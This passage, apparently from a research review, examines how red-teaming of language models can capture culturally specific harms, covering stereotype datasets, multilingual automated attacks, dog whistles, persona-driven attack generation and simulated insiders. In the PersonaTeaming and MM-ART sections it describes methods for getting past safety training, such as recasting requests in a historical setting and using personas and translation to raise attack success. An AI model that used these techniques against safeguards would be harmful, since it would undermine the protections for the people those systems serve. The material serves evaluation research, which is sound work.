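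This is evidence for automation, but nobody yet knows how many of the 3,917 entries describe beliefs that people hold. The team reviewed the first 500 and judged about 95% appropriate, but the review removed only clear nonsense and off-topic entries. Entries about ethnic groups needed the most scrutiny, and full checking was still under way when the paper appeared. A fluent model can easily attach a plausible vice to a real place name, even if nobody holds that belief. *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) found that when people and models interpreted abstract art and inkblots, the models' stereotypes differed from people's in content and structure as well as in strength.

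False entries do less damage in red-teaming than in a published dataset, because a tester can try an idea and drop it if nobody objects, but they do add work for whoever judges the results. The model also had help from over a thousand examples that Africans had written, and the researchers found that asking without examples gave less reliable results. Dev, Jha and colleagues (2023), in *Building Stereotype Repositories with Complementary Approaches*, argue for combining communities and models in this way, so that each makes up for the other's weaknesses.

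### Finding stereotypes without asking for them

A program may be able to find stereotypes by counting, without having to list them first. In *StereoTales*, Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) asked 23 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, for short stories in ten languages. Each prompt specified one fact about the main character, such as their religion, and one situation, such as going to a job interview. The model made up the rest. Three small language models then read each of the roughly 650,000 stories and recorded the character's age, income, job and other attributes.

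The researchers looked for traits that turned up too often together, using a measure called lift:

lift = (share of stories about group A with trait B) / (share of all stories with trait B)

If 30% of stories about Jewish characters put them in finance, compared with 10% of all stories, the lift is 3. Le Jeune and colleagues kept every statistically significant association with a lift of at least 2, which left 1,580. The link between Jewish characters and finance appeared in 12 of the 23 models.

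This approach has an advantage over asking for a list because no model had to name a stereotype or agree to write an offensive one. A reader of any single story might not have noticed anything wrong. The approach also worked on models that score almost perfectly on older tests of bias. Every model produced between 20 and 45 associations that human raters considered harmful. About half of a model's harmful associations appeared in no more than two of the ten languages, so a test in English alone would have missed many of them.

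The method has no fixed list of stereotypes, but it builds them from a fixed list of 19 attributes with 79 possible values. Caste is not one of the attributes, even though Hindi was one of the ten languages. Sub-Saharan Africa is a single value, and none of the ten languages comes from there. If a model repeatedly portrayed Ewe characters as practising witchcraft, the program would record the characters as sub-Saharan African but would not record the witchcraft.

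The human check has a similar limit. The raters were 247 residents of the United Kingdom, 89.9% of them White. About eight raters judged how strongly they agreed that each association reinforced a harmful stereotype, and it counted as harmful only if the median rating was "agree" or higher. An association that offended one rater with family in Punjab and puzzled the other seven would have counted as harmless. Le Jeune and colleagues chose a single country to get consistent ratings. They acknowledge that these raters may have missed harms specific to other cultures, and they treat their counts as lower bounds.

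A different panel can rate the same associations without new stories. Adding an attribute such as caste is harder, because someone has to think of it and then process the stories again. A current model could perhaps read a sample of the stories and suggest new attributes, which would remove much of the dependence on the original catalogue.

### Seven categories in seven languages

Automated testing in many languages does not necessarily draw on local knowledge. *Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs* (Singhania, Dupuy and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 195% more unsafe results from conversations in other languages than from single English prompts. Its system, MM-ART, starts with five prompts written by people. A small model writes similar ones in English, and the system machine-translates them. After each answer, another model writes the next message in English, and the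 system translates that too.

The 195% combines two changes:

| Language | Unsafe after one exchange | Unsafe after five exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| English | 21% | 36% |
| Japanese | 34% | 62% |

The rise from 21% to 62% is the reported 195% increase. After five exchanges in each language, the Japanese rate is still 72% higher than the English one. These rates are averages across four target models, all now old, including Llama 3.1 and Mistral Large 2. The judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, read English translations of the answers.

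MM-ART provokes harms effectively, and a developer would be foolish to test only in English when translation takes so little effort. But MM-ART adds very little to the list of harms to test for. Every attack belonged to one of seven categories, such as self-injury or privacy, and nothing about Japan entered the conversation unless the target model's replies introduced it. Human-written opening prompts were also more varied in meaning than the generated ones, and Singhania and colleagues acknowledge that the generated prompts' range of topics depends heavily on the human examples.

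### Knowing a code word and volunteering it

The best measurement of what a model leaves out of a list comes from work on dog whistles, expressions that sound harmless to most people but carry a second, often hateful, meaning for a particular group. "Cosmopolitan", for example, can be code for "Jewish". In *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns*, Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues (2023) collected 340 dog whistles, mostly American. They asked GPT-3 for examples, and also gave it each term and asked what it meant.

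When asked for examples, GPT-3 produced 153 of the 340 terms, or 45%. It listed 69.4% of those common in speeches and other formal settings, but only 12.9% of those from online slang. When shown the terms, it explained 80.3% correctly at least once in twelve differently worded attempts. Together, these figures allow a rough breakdown:

| GPT-3's performance | Terms | Share of 340 |
|---|---|---|
| Listed when asked for examples | 153 | 45% |
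| Not listed, but explained when shown | At least 120 | At least 35% |
| Never explained | 67 | 20% |

GPT-3 therefore had some knowledge of at least 120 of the 187 terms that it failed to list. Only 8.5% of its explanations were right when the prompt included neither a definition of a dog whistle nor a hint that the term had a secret meaning, but 54.3% were right when it included both. Some of the improvement may be guesswork, since a model can sometimes work out a phrase's secret meaning once it is told that there is one.

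The 45% probably overstates GPT-3's performance in one respect, because the model wasn't tested on code words that only insiders knew. Mendelsohn and colleagues were outsiders to nearly all of the groups that use these terms, and those groups had every reason not to help them. The researchers gathered the terms from academic papers, news reports and public wikis, so every term was already public.

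GPT-3 is very old, and a current model would almost certainly list more of the 340. But a repeat of the test would be hard to interpret, because the glossary has been online since 2023 and models may have seen it in training, as *Making FETCH! Happen* (2024) warns. Newer work has tended to test recognition instead. *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026) tested whether models including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2 could tell which Chinese customer reviews contained coded language. Gemini caught the most but raised more false alarms, and DeepSeek had the best balance between the two. The prompt supplied a definition and examples, so the models did not have to come up with any code words.

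### Why a model leaves something out

A model can fail to list a harm because its training data didn't cover it, because it learned about the harm but doesn't mention it unprompted, or because it refuses to answer. Published totals usually combine these cases, although a developer would need to respond to each differently.

Suppose parents in Kano name 50 things they would not want in a bedtime story. A developer asks a current model for the same kind of list, and it gives 20 of them. The developer then asks separately about animals, food, funerals and days of the week, and the model adds 15. It declines to discuss 3 that concern ethnic groups. For the remaining 12, the developer mixes the parents' answers with 12 invented ones and asks which are real. The model picks 7 of the parents' answers and only 1 of the invented ones. By the usual count, the model missed 30 items, but it had information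 about most of them and seems to lack it for only about 5.

| Reason for the miss | Would better prompting help? | Would a newer model help? |
|---|---|---|
| Never saw the material | No, unless the prompt supplies it | Only if somebody has recorded it since |
| Knows it but doesn't volunteer it | Yes, often a great deal | Probably |
| Refuses | Sometimes | Not reliably |

A model's failure to volunteer a harm it knows about is the easiest failure to fix. The results for GPT-3 show how much a definition and a hint can help, and *AfriStereo* shows how much detail a set of local examples can bring out. A developer doesn't need to know that cats matter in Kano to ask about animals, and a program can ask about hundreds of ordinary subjects in several languages for very little money. So a study that gives the model only one English prompt, such as "list the harms", doesn't compare it fairly with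 insiders.

Refusals depend on how a company has trained its model, so making a model more capable doesn't remove them. Singhania and colleagues had the same problem as the *AfriStereo* team when Llama and Claude would not write attacks, so they used two small Mistral models with less safety training. Those models will write the attacks but may know less. Companies can avoid this trade-off by using versions of their own models without the refusal training, but a university in Dakar is unlikely to have that option. Both can use Le Jeune and colleagues' approach, because a model that won't list stereotypes will still write a story.

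The hardest problem is material missing from the training data. Davani, Pérez-Urbina and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Comprehensive Framework to Operationalize Social Stereotypes for Responsible AI Evaluations* that generated lists work only for groups the training data covered, which leaves gaps for marginalised groups that online text seldom discusses. A model's knowledge can also go out of date soon after its training ends because, according to *Beyond Surface Forms* (2026), people may replace code words once outsiders recognise them. Giving the model newer text can help. *IYKYK* (2025) describes a method that builds lists of extremist slang from social patterns and changes over time in online conversations, with experts checking the results.

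Newer text doesn't help a model learn beliefs that people pass on only by word of mouth. Verma and colleagues had to make 410 phone calls to collect such beliefs, and they suspect that they missed people in remote areas who had no phone or no reliable signal. Later models can learn the answers they collected, which are now online.

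## Do simulated personas supply what real members of a group know?

A language model often fails to mention harms it has learned about, and giving it a persona, such as a market trader in Kano, may lead it to mention some of them. Some developers also hope the model will notice what a real trader would notice. Tests of personas in red teaming provide little evidence that personas do either, because they mostly measure how often attacks succeed.

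### Matching a persona to a prompt

*PersonaTeaming*, from Carnegie Mellon University and Apple, adds personas to RainbowPlus, the attack generator that keeps many prompts in each cell of its grid. It starts from a seed prompt, which is a harmful request that somebody has already written, and takes four steps:

1. A language model writes a new persona that should be good at producing harmful variations of the seed prompt. The developer chooses whether to ask for red-teaming experts or everyday users.
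2. A model scores how well the new persona and the current one suit the seed prompt, from 0 to 1. It considers their background, behaviour and skills, and whether they offer an unusual angle.
3. The program keeps the persona with the higher score. The new one wins ties, which stops the program from settling on a single favourite.
4. A model rewrites the seed prompt as that persona would phrase it.

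The scoring step favours personas that suit a harm somebody has already chosen. If the seed prompt is a request for a drug recipe, a chemistry student will probably score higher than a grandmother in Kano. The program would then discard the grandmother persona and lose anything about cats that the model might have written from her description.

The template for everyday users also restricts who is likely to appear. It has fields for state, Hispanic origin, and identification as a Democrat, Republican or Independent. The only options for religion are "None" and "Religious". A model could still describe a Hausa trader in the free-text background field, but much of the form steers it towards the United States.

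### Experts succeed more, everyday users vary more

The May 2026 version of the study tested personas against six target models, all now old: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two sizes of Qwen2.5. GPT-4o rewrote the prompts and judged the answers. The researchers wrote four fixed personas themselves and had the program generate the others. The table gives averages over the six targets. The researchers measured variety by how few words the prompts share.

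| Persona added to RainbowPlus | Attack success rate | Variety of wording |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.153 | 0.592 |
| Political strategist (expert) | 0.210 | 0.553 |
| Historical revisionist (expert) | 0.257 | 0.580 |
| Stay-at-home mother (user) | 0.143 | 0.565 |
| Yoga instructor (user) | 0.133 | 0.633 |
| Generated experts | 0.223 | 0.632 |
| Generated everyday users | 0.160 | 0.670 |

Generated experts raised the success rate by 46% and made the wording more varied. Generated everyday users produced the most varied prompts but hardly improved the success rate, and they lowered it on both Gemini models. The two fixed everyday users did worse than no persona. *Persona Teaming* (Deng, Kim and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, tested only GPT-4o and found that every persona added to RainbowPlus raised its success rate.

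The most successful persona, the historical revisionist, worked largely by moving requests into the past, as in "In the 1920s, how can we...?" This is a known way around safety training, and RainbowPlus already had an attack style based on it. The persona seems to have led the model to use this trick more often, which requires no knowledge of what historians notice.

The stay-at-home mother is an even clearer case. The persona is a 34-year-old in Austin, Texas, who is sometimes lonely late at night. The terms most typical of her successful prompts included "homemade" and "mom discreetly", but also "1920s", "prohibition era" and "great depression". A real mother of two small children might have asked about a baby's fever at three in the morning and recognized a dangerous answer. Nothing steered the program toward such questions, because all of its seed prompts came from HarmBench, the standard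 English list of harmful requests.

No real member of any simulated group took part in the comparison, so the results can't show whether personas recover what a group knows. They do show that personas can vary the wording of known requests and sometimes make them more effective. Deng and colleagues write that their method is "not designed to realistically emulate" how red-teamers with these backgrounds would attack. In the later version, they add that personas can be "fairly stereotypical", and one practitioner who tried the tool thought most of the rewritten prompts sounded like outsiders describing a group.

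### Speaking as an insider, sounding like an outsider

Better evidence for that practitioner's impression comes from outside red teaming. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) tested whether a model speaking as a member of a group resembles its members or outsiders' imitations of them. The study recruited 3,200 people in the United States and covered 16 identities defined by race, gender, age and disability. For each identity, it collected answers from members and from outsiders who imagined how a member would answer.

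Four models then answered the same open questions "from the perspective of" each group, 100 times per question. The models were GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 2 7B and Wizard Vicuna Uncensored 7B, all run in mid-2023 and now very old. The researchers compared the models' answers with both sets of human answers, using six measures of similarity in wording, meaning and overall attitude. The table shows how often a model's answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations, for the three identities with the strongest effect on the first question.

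| Identity | What is it like to be one in America? | Two political questions |
|---|---|---|
| White person | 23 of 24 comparisons | 15 of 48 |
| Person with impaired vision | 18 of 24 | 27 of 48 |
| Non-binary person | 16 of 24 | 32 of 48 |

On the political questions, the models also resembled outsiders in more than half of the comparisons for women and for Generation Z. When GPT-4 wrote about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it said that it couldn't fully see the images of crowds at the border. A sighted person playing that role might well write this, but someone who actually had impaired vision would more likely just give their views on immigration.

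The six measures applied to each model's answers overlap, so 23 results out of 24 should count for much less than 23 independent confirmations. The effect also varied between groups and disappeared in narrower tasks, such as judging whether a message was offensive. The evidence supports only the claim that these models often sounded like outsiders when they spoke for certain groups.

More consistently, the models' answers varied less than people's did, for all four models on every question and by nearly every measure. When the researchers sorted each set of 100 answers into five levels, those from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to fall into only three. When answering as non-binary people, the models kept writing about others ignoring their pronouns, while the real participants included someone who used both "he" and "they". Raising the temperature, which makes word choice more random, didn't solve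 the problem, because GPT-4 began to write nonsense before its answers became as varied in meaning as people's.

A simulated panel of insiders would be seriously flawed if its answers varied too little. Only some of the students in Nigeria objected to the cat's eye, but a hundred simulated residents of Kano might all object or all approve, and the developer would mistake that uniformity for a real consensus.

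### Who wrote the training text?

Wang and colleagues suggest that the models sound like outsiders because online text rarely records who wrote it. A blind person who reviews a restaurant usually has no reason to mention being blind, so a model can't learn from the review how blind people write about restaurants. When the words "blind person" appear, the author may well be a relative, a doctor or a journalist. A prompt that uses those words is therefore likely to produce the kind of text others write about blind people rather than the kind blind people write.

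This could explain why the effect was so strong for White people, even though they are usually well represented online. White Americans seldom mention their own race, so a lot of the text that mentions it comes from other people. If this is right, a model trained on a lot of a community's writing could still imitate its members badly, because it can't tell which writing is theirs.

Names often appear next to text their owners wrote, so the researchers tried replacing labels such as "Black man" with names such as Darnell Pierre. The answers for Black men and women usually moved closer to those of real members, though not all the way. Names helped less for White people, and they can't indicate blindness. A typical Hausa name might work better than "a Hausa person" in a prompt about Kano, but the experiment covered only American identities.

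The researchers' explanation for the lack of variety is less convincing. They blame cross-entropy, the usual measure of error in training, for rewarding the likeliest text. Suppose that 70% of a group would give one answer and 30% another, and that the model gives the first answer with probability q. Its average error is:

error = −0.7 × ln(q) − 0.3 × ln(1 − q)

This is lowest when q is 0.7 rather than 1, so a model that learned perfectly would reproduce the split. Another possible cause is later training, which teaches models to be helpful and inoffensive. Wang and colleagues suspect this in the GPT models, but answers from the "uncensored" model, whose makers had removed moralising examples from its training data, also lacked variety. The cause matters because a company can change its later training much more easily than it can change what people have written online.

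### Measuring caricature

Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023) show in *CoMPosT* how a persona can displace the topic it is supposed to discuss. They define a caricature as a simulation that makes a persona recognisable by exaggerating its distinctive features. They had GPT-4 write as 15 personas on a range of topics. For comparison, they also had it write about each topic as "a person" and write as each persona with no topic.

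The researchers identified the words typical of each persona and each topic, and measured how far a text leaned towards the persona's. They then put each simulation on a scale:

exaggeration = (simulation − topic alone) / (persona alone − topic alone)

A score of 0 means the text reads like anyone's comment on the topic, and a score of 1 means it reads like the persona speaking on no particular topic. For example, if the topic alone measures −0.2, the persona alone 0.4 and the simulation 0.1, the score is 0.3 / 0.6, or 0.5.

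In simulated posts to an online forum, non-binary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas scored highest. When GPT-4 wrote about computers and electronics as a non-binary person, it wrote mostly about identity, so a tester simulated this way would be little use for finding faults in a laptop.

Broad topics such as health produced more caricature than specific ones such as overcoming a fear of driving. A developer who uses a persona to test bedtime stories should therefore ask about a particular story instead of children's education in general. But a low caricature score doesn't guarantee a good simulation. The simulated women scored low, yet one wrote a stereotypical post about how happy she was with her new vacuum cleaner.

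### Right advice in the wrong voice

A persona can be accurate about a group's circumstances and still misrepresent its members. In *Understanding Down Syndrome Stereotypes in LLM-Based Personas*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested Persona-L, in which a language model speaks as a person with Down syndrome and draws on published accounts of people's lives. Ten relatives, carers and professionals each created three personas and talked with one of them.

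Participants found most of the personas' facts right. The personas mentioned visual schedules, checklists and social skills groups, which they recognised as useful support. But the voice was too cheerful, too polished and far too wordy. One participant, whose stepbrother has Down syndrome, said that one suggestion was the right advice but that he would never say it. Another thought the system had taken its material from websites about Down syndrome.

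Persona-L's list of options also caused problems. It allowed no age above 40, because its source material covered people aged 10 to 40. Several participants saw this as an outdated assumption that people with Down syndrome die young. The developers thought the limit was neutral, but people who knew the community recognised it as harmful.

The participants were close observers of people with Down syndrome but did not have it themselves, and they had their own assumptions. One thought a person would have to be "very high functioning" to work as a waiter, which some waiters with Down syndrome might dispute. The study therefore shows that the personas failed to convince people who knew the community well, but not how people with Down syndrome would have judged them.

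### Closest to Black opinion, furthest from White

The evidence does not show a simple pattern of models simulating majorities well and minorities badly. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) tested five open models, which are also now old: Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 27B and two sizes of OLMo 2. The models answered 100 questions from American opinion surveys as members of eight groups defined by race and gender. The researchers measured how much each model's distribution of answers differed from the real group's.

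The answers were closest for Black personas and furthest for White ones. For the best model, OLMo 2 7B, the distance was 0.12 for Black personas and 0.15 to 0.16 for White ones, compared with 0.25 for random answers. The two largest Llama and Gemma models did worse than random answers. In 88% of cases, Llama 3.3 70B put more than 99.9% of its probability on a single option. It often chose the majority view correctly, but it gave minority views almost no probability.

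The ranking changed when the same models wrote free-text self-descriptions as each persona. The self-descriptions for non-binary, Hispanic and Middle Eastern personas were the most stereotyped and the least varied. Those for Black personas mentioned "resilience" and "strength", even though the survey answers for Black personas had been the most accurate. Although every prompt was in English, up to 10.5% of the texts for Hispanic personas were in another language.

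A model can thus match a group's opinions while caricaturing how its members talk. Pollsters publish American opinions on immigration and guns, broken down by race, so a model has plenty to learn from. No comparable survey covers what parents in Kano think of a cat's eye. Matching the American results is therefore weak evidence that a persona could supply that kind of knowledge.

Including surnames in the prompt reduced stereotyping, as Wang and colleagues had found with first names and surnames. Giving the persona's race and gender through a short exchange of questions and answers also reduced stereotyping, and it brought the survey answers closer to real opinion. A red-teaming study that uses only prompts like "You are a Hispanic woman" may therefore underestimate what a simulated persona can do.

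### Variety without identity

Even a persona that isn't faithful can be useful in red teaming if it leads a model to suggest something new, which a tester can then check with real people. Wang and colleagues also tested this use. In one question, they asked what harms might come from an imaginary app that lets people rent one another's personalities, which is close to asking a red-teamer to think of new harms.

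The researchers prompted each model with three personas of each kind, collected 33 answers from each persona, and measured how wide a range the 99 answers for each kind covered. The kinds included races, genders, ages, personality types, star signs and random short biographies, with details such as a cat named George and a liking for chicken and rice. Every model could reach its widest coverage without personas based on race, gender, age or disability. The random biographies did best on three of the four models, and prompts with no persona generally did worst.

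This helps anyone who wants more ideas, but it undermines the claim that the ideas come from the simulated group. Liking chicken and rice gives no insight into the harms of renting personalities. Any concrete detail may simply push the model away from its usual answer. The measures also rewarded difference rather than quality, and the biographies may have scored higher partly because the models often repeated details from them.

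To test whether a persona of a Kano parent adds knowledge, researchers would have to compare it with other prompts besides a bare one. They could give the model a random biography, or ask it directly what parents in Kano might object to. If the direct question recovered as many of the harms that real parents report as the persona did, the persona would have added nothing beyond the mention of Kano.

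### A persona built from an interview

The personas discussed so far are short descriptions that fit thousands of people. A more promising approach is to simulate one real person at a time. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues built simulations of 1,052 Americans from two-hour interviews. A language model (GPT-4o, according to the news site The Decoder) received a person's whole transcript and answered new questions as that person.

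The participants answered the same questions twice, two weeks apart, because people don't always give the same answers. The researchers divided the simulation's accuracy by the person's consistency. If someone repeats 80% of their answers and the simulation matches 68%, it scores 68 / 80, or 85%. The average score was also 85% on the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes, according to *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents*, a Stanford HAI policy brief by the researchers.

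*Synthetic Personalities* (2026), a later study of simulations built from existing survey data, cites slightly different figures for the same work:

| Information or test | Score |
|---|---|
| Social survey, demographic facts only | 0.74 |
| Social survey, interview | 0.83 |
| Social survey, interview and earlier survey answers | 0.86 |
| Personality test | 0.80 |
| Economic games | 0.66 |

The interview clearly helped, although demographic facts alone were enough for most of the score. Park told Stanford HAI that interviews capture people's idiosyncrasies, so the model relies less often on generalisations about race. This addresses the main complaint about short personas. A transcript is also in the insider's own words, so the model doesn't have to infer which online text came from people like them.

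The weakest result was for economic games, which test what people do with money rather than what they say they believe. This may be a warning for red teaming, because objecting to a picture on sight is also a reaction rather than a stated opinion. But the games differ from the survey in many other ways, and the experiment did not test reactions to harmful outputs.

### Testing the twins on new questions

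Researchers call a simulation of a particular person a "digital twin". *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test of them, with 19 new studies and 164 outcomes, from trust in hiring algorithms to willingness to share misinformation. The researchers built the twins from questionnaires rather than interviews. For each of 1,784 Americans, they gave the model all of that person's earlier answers to more than 500 questions about personality, abilities and preferences.

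The researchers measured accuracy by how close the twin's answer was to the person's. If the person chose 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin chose 6, the accuracy was 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. They also measured correlation, which shows whether the twins of people with unusually high answers gave high answers too.

| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
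| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The twins were 75% accurate, barely better than the 73% scored by a model with no information about the person. Using the full questionnaires instead of 14 demographic facts improved accuracy, but not by a statistically significant amount. It did improve the correlation, so the twins captured something specific to the individual, though a correlation of 0.2 is still weak.

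The twins were not much better at representing the group. Their average answer missed the real average by 0.352 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much people differ). The average of n randomly chosen people typically misses by 1/√n standard deviations, or about 0.35 when n is eight. So a developer who wanted the average view could have learned roughly as much by asking eight people as by running the whole panel of twins, and the eight people could also have mentioned something the questions didn't cover.

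These results don't refute the interview study. Interviews let people explain themselves instead of choosing from a list, so the transcripts may hold much more of what matters than questionnaire answers do. Park and colleagues also measured correlation across many questions for each person, while Peng and colleagues measured it across people for each question. Park and colleagues' method makes it easier to score well, because a model can learn which statements nearly everyone accepts or rejects.

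They also point out that outsiders can't check how much the interviews overlapped with the test questions, because the transcripts aren't public. If the interviewer and the survey both asked about religion, the model may only have had to look up the answer in the transcript. Looking up answers may be enough to predict survey responses, but finding unfamiliar harms is harder because it requires answers to questions nobody has asked yet.

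### What the interview leaves out

Suppose a researcher interviews a mother in Kano for two hours about her childhood, work, faith and family, and she never mentions cats. A model then reads the transcript and, playing her, looks at the picture of the cat's eye.

The model might still object to the picture. Perhaps she described how her grandmother protected newborn babies from witchcraft, and the model connects this with what it has learned elsewhere about cats. The transcript would then have helped without containing the answer. If she said nothing related to witchcraft, any objection would have to come from the model's general knowledge, and a one-line persona might have produced it too. If the model hasn't learned to associate cats with witchcraft either, it will probably accept the picture, however accurately it reproduces her political views.

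High average accuracy can't distinguish these cases. To tell them apart, researchers would have to show the mother new pictures after the interview, record her objections, and set aside any that are already in the transcript. They could then check how many of the remaining objections her simulation predicts, and whether it does better than a simulation based only on her age, sex and city. None of the studies of interview-based simulations or digital twins described here ran such a test.

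Finding suitable transcripts would also be difficult. *InterviewSim* (2026) uses public interviews, which saves the cost of conducting new ones. But journalists and broadcasters choose whom to interview, and they rarely choose market traders in Kano.

A good interviewer could ask directly about omens, animals and babies, and would learn much more than a general life history contains. The mother would still think of some objections only when she saw a picture. If the interviewer brought pictures, the mother herself would be doing the red teaming and finding the harm. Her simulation could then apply what she said to thousands of similar pictures, which would be valuable.

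## Can tacit knowledge be learned from text?

A mother in Kano who talks for two hours without mentioning cats, then objects to a picture of one, illustrates the philosopher Michael Polanyi's 1966 remark that "we can know more than we can tell". *Improving Tacit Knowledge Acquisition* (Simić, Olarte Martinez et al., 2025) points out that this is a difficulty for language models, which depend on people's ability to put what they know into words.

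Polanyi's main example was that we can pick out a friend's face in a crowd but usually can't explain how. He noted that the police got around this by giving witnesses a large set of pictures of noses, mouths and other features. Witnesses could put together a good likeness without describing the face, but they still couldn't explain how they matched the pictures to their memory.

Software has since learned to recognise faces from photographs, although nobody could describe how people do it. A machine can therefore sometimes learn what people cannot state, if that knowledge leaves traces in its training data.

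Conversations can contain traces of tacit knowledge. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026), language models used conversations in which experts tutored people in mathematics to produce notes on the tacit knowledge the experts seemed to be using. Novices who trained on these notes came significantly closer to the experts' performance, and the notes worked better than the experts' own statements of what they knew. This is another reason to record insiders as they react to a chatbot's answers, as well as asking them for a list of harms.

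### Unstated, bodily and social knowledge

Harry Collins, a sociologist at Cardiff University, argues that people use "tacit" for three different kinds of knowledge. In his 2010 book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, he sorts them by why the knowledge stays unstated.

Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that could be put into words but hasn't been, perhaps because it is secret or nobody has asked. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, give the example of an early gas laser. Scientists who worked only from circuit diagrams put the heavy capacitor on the bench, and their lasers failed. Those who spent time with a group whose laser worked copied its practice of mounting the capacitor upside down above the electrode, which kept a connecting wire short. The reason the short wire mattered became widely understood only later.

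The student's belief about monitor lizards was relational in the same way. A model could now learn it from the published annotations, but there will always be other beliefs that nobody has written down yet.

Somatic tacit knowledge depends on the body. A cyclist can balance without being able to explain how, and reading about the physics won't keep a beginner upright. Suppose a chatbot explains how to lift an elderly parent out of bed. The instructions might look correct, but an experienced carer would know from the feel of the weight that following them would end in a fall. A model can't feel the weight, but it might still learn to recognise the bad advice, because carers write and talk about their accidents.

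Collective tacit knowledge comes from living in a society, because the right action changes with the situation. Collins and Thorne contrast a salute, which is the same movement every time, with a greeting, which can suit one occasion but seem hostile, foreign or joking on another. A chatbot could offend a widow by opening a letter of condolence with a cheerful phrase her friends use on market days. No list of polite phrases would cover every such case, and Collins thinks people learn to handle them only through socialisation, which means growing into a community by taking part in its life.

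Some of the disagreement about whether models can have tacit knowledge is about what the term means. Budding (2025) argues in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* that they can acquire it under the philosopher Martin Davies's definition, which concerns the internal structure that causes a system's behaviour. A model could meet that definition for English grammar and still choose the wrong greeting for the widow.

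### Learning from talk alone

One of the best arguments that a model could replace an insider also comes from Collins. In *Interactional expertise as a third kind of knowledge*, Collins (2004) argued that a person can learn a community's language without sharing the kind of body that shaped it. Someone with interactional expertise can discuss a practice and make sound judgments about it, as practitioners do, without being able to do it.

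The strongest version of the claim is that talk alone can, in principle, make a person indistinguishable from a practitioner in any test that uses only language. On this view, someone who has been blind and used a wheelchair since birth could understand tennis as well as a lifelong player, just by talking to players at length. In *Expertise Revisited I*, Collins and Evans (2015) call this a conjecture and think it needs some modification, because certain conditions present from birth may affect how the brain develops. Testing a chatbot mostly involves language, so if the conjecture is roughly right, a tester doesn't need the physical experience of a carer or a tennis player.

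But interactional expertise requires more than the right vocabulary. In 2000 Collins argued with Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, a project to detect gravitational waves. Barish said a small prototype had already shown that the full-size detector could overcome background noise. Collins asked whether some noise might depend on how the detector was configured. Barish agreed that it could, but considered such noise a practical problem rather than a fundamental one. Collins challenged readers who had followed the explanation to that point to come up with his question themselves. Red-teamers also need to be able to come up with such questions, which is harder than understanding a community's answers.

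### Passing as someone else

Collins and Evans test interactional expertise with the imitation game, a relative of the Turing test. A judge from a group sends written questions to another member of the group and to an outsider pretending to be one, then tries to tell them apart.

*Studies of Expertise and Experience* (Collins, 2016) describes an imitation game in which Collins posed as a gravitational-wave physicist. A specialist sent seven technical questions to Collins and to a real physicist. Nine other specialists compared the answers, knowing that one set came from Collins. Seven could not tell which set was his, and the other two thought he was the physicist.

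The test was easier to pass because the rules banned mathematical questions and the organisers removed obvious stylistic clues from the answers. In *Spot the physicist*, a Physics World review of a book by Collins and Evans, the reviewer asked an experimental physicist in the field about the ban, and the physicist said that mathematics was central to the work. The reviewer also thought that a physicist from another field would judge a technical paper better than a sociologist who could pass the test.

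In games with whole groups, blind people passed as sighted 86% of the time, while sighted people passed as blind only 13% of the time, though the groups were small. Colour-blind people were also better at passing as people with normal colour vision than those people were at passing as colour-blind. Collins and Evans attribute the difference to immersion, because blind people spend their lives among sighted people who talk about views, glances and colours, while most sighted people rarely talk to anyone who is blind.

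Ribeiro and Lima argued that the results could instead be due to differences between the judges. Colour-blind people know that others wrongly imagine them reading traffic lights by position, so a colour-blind judge can ask about traffic lights and catch a pretender. Judges with normal colour vision find it harder to think of a revealing question, because they take their own way of seeing for granted. In *A thousand words is worth a picture*, Collins and Evans (2016) accept that judges affect the outcome, but point out that colour-blind judges must have learned what other people believe by talking to them, and that pretenders still need plausible answers.

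Both explanations suggest weaknesses in an attack generator that has learned mostly from the majority's writing. It may be poor at imitating a minority and at thinking of questions that would expose a chatbot's ignorance of that minority.

### Crossing a road without seeing it

A later experiment tested judging separately from pretending, and its results fit the theory less well. In *The Modified Imitation Game* (Arsal, Suss and colleagues, 2021), eight blind and eight sighted people described how they would cross a busy junction, once as themselves and once pretending to belong to the other group. Another 221 people, who could not ask questions, judged whether each of the 32 descriptions was genuine. The table gives the judges' sensitivity, where 0 means guessing.

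| Judges | Spotting sighted people posing as blind | Spotting blind people posing as sighted |
|---|---|---|
| 46 blind people | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| 39 sighted mobility specialists | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| 136 sighted people with little contact with blind people | 0.44 | 0.67 |

A judge who favours neither answer would be right about 68% of the time with a sensitivity of 0.94, and about 59% of the time with 0.44. The blind judges were therefore clearly better at spotting sighted pretenders, but they still made many mistakes.

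The specialists train blind people to get around safely and had done so for 13 years on average. They scored higher than the other sighted judges, but the difference was not statistically significant. If immersion works as Collins and Evans suggest, those years of contact should have made a clearer difference. The sighted judges' success at spotting blind people who pretended to be sighted also counts against the theory, which predicted that a lifetime among sighted people would make such pretenders convincing. Length may have given away some of the sighted people who pretended to be blind, since their accounts averaged 184 words, compared with 338 for genuine accounts by blind people.

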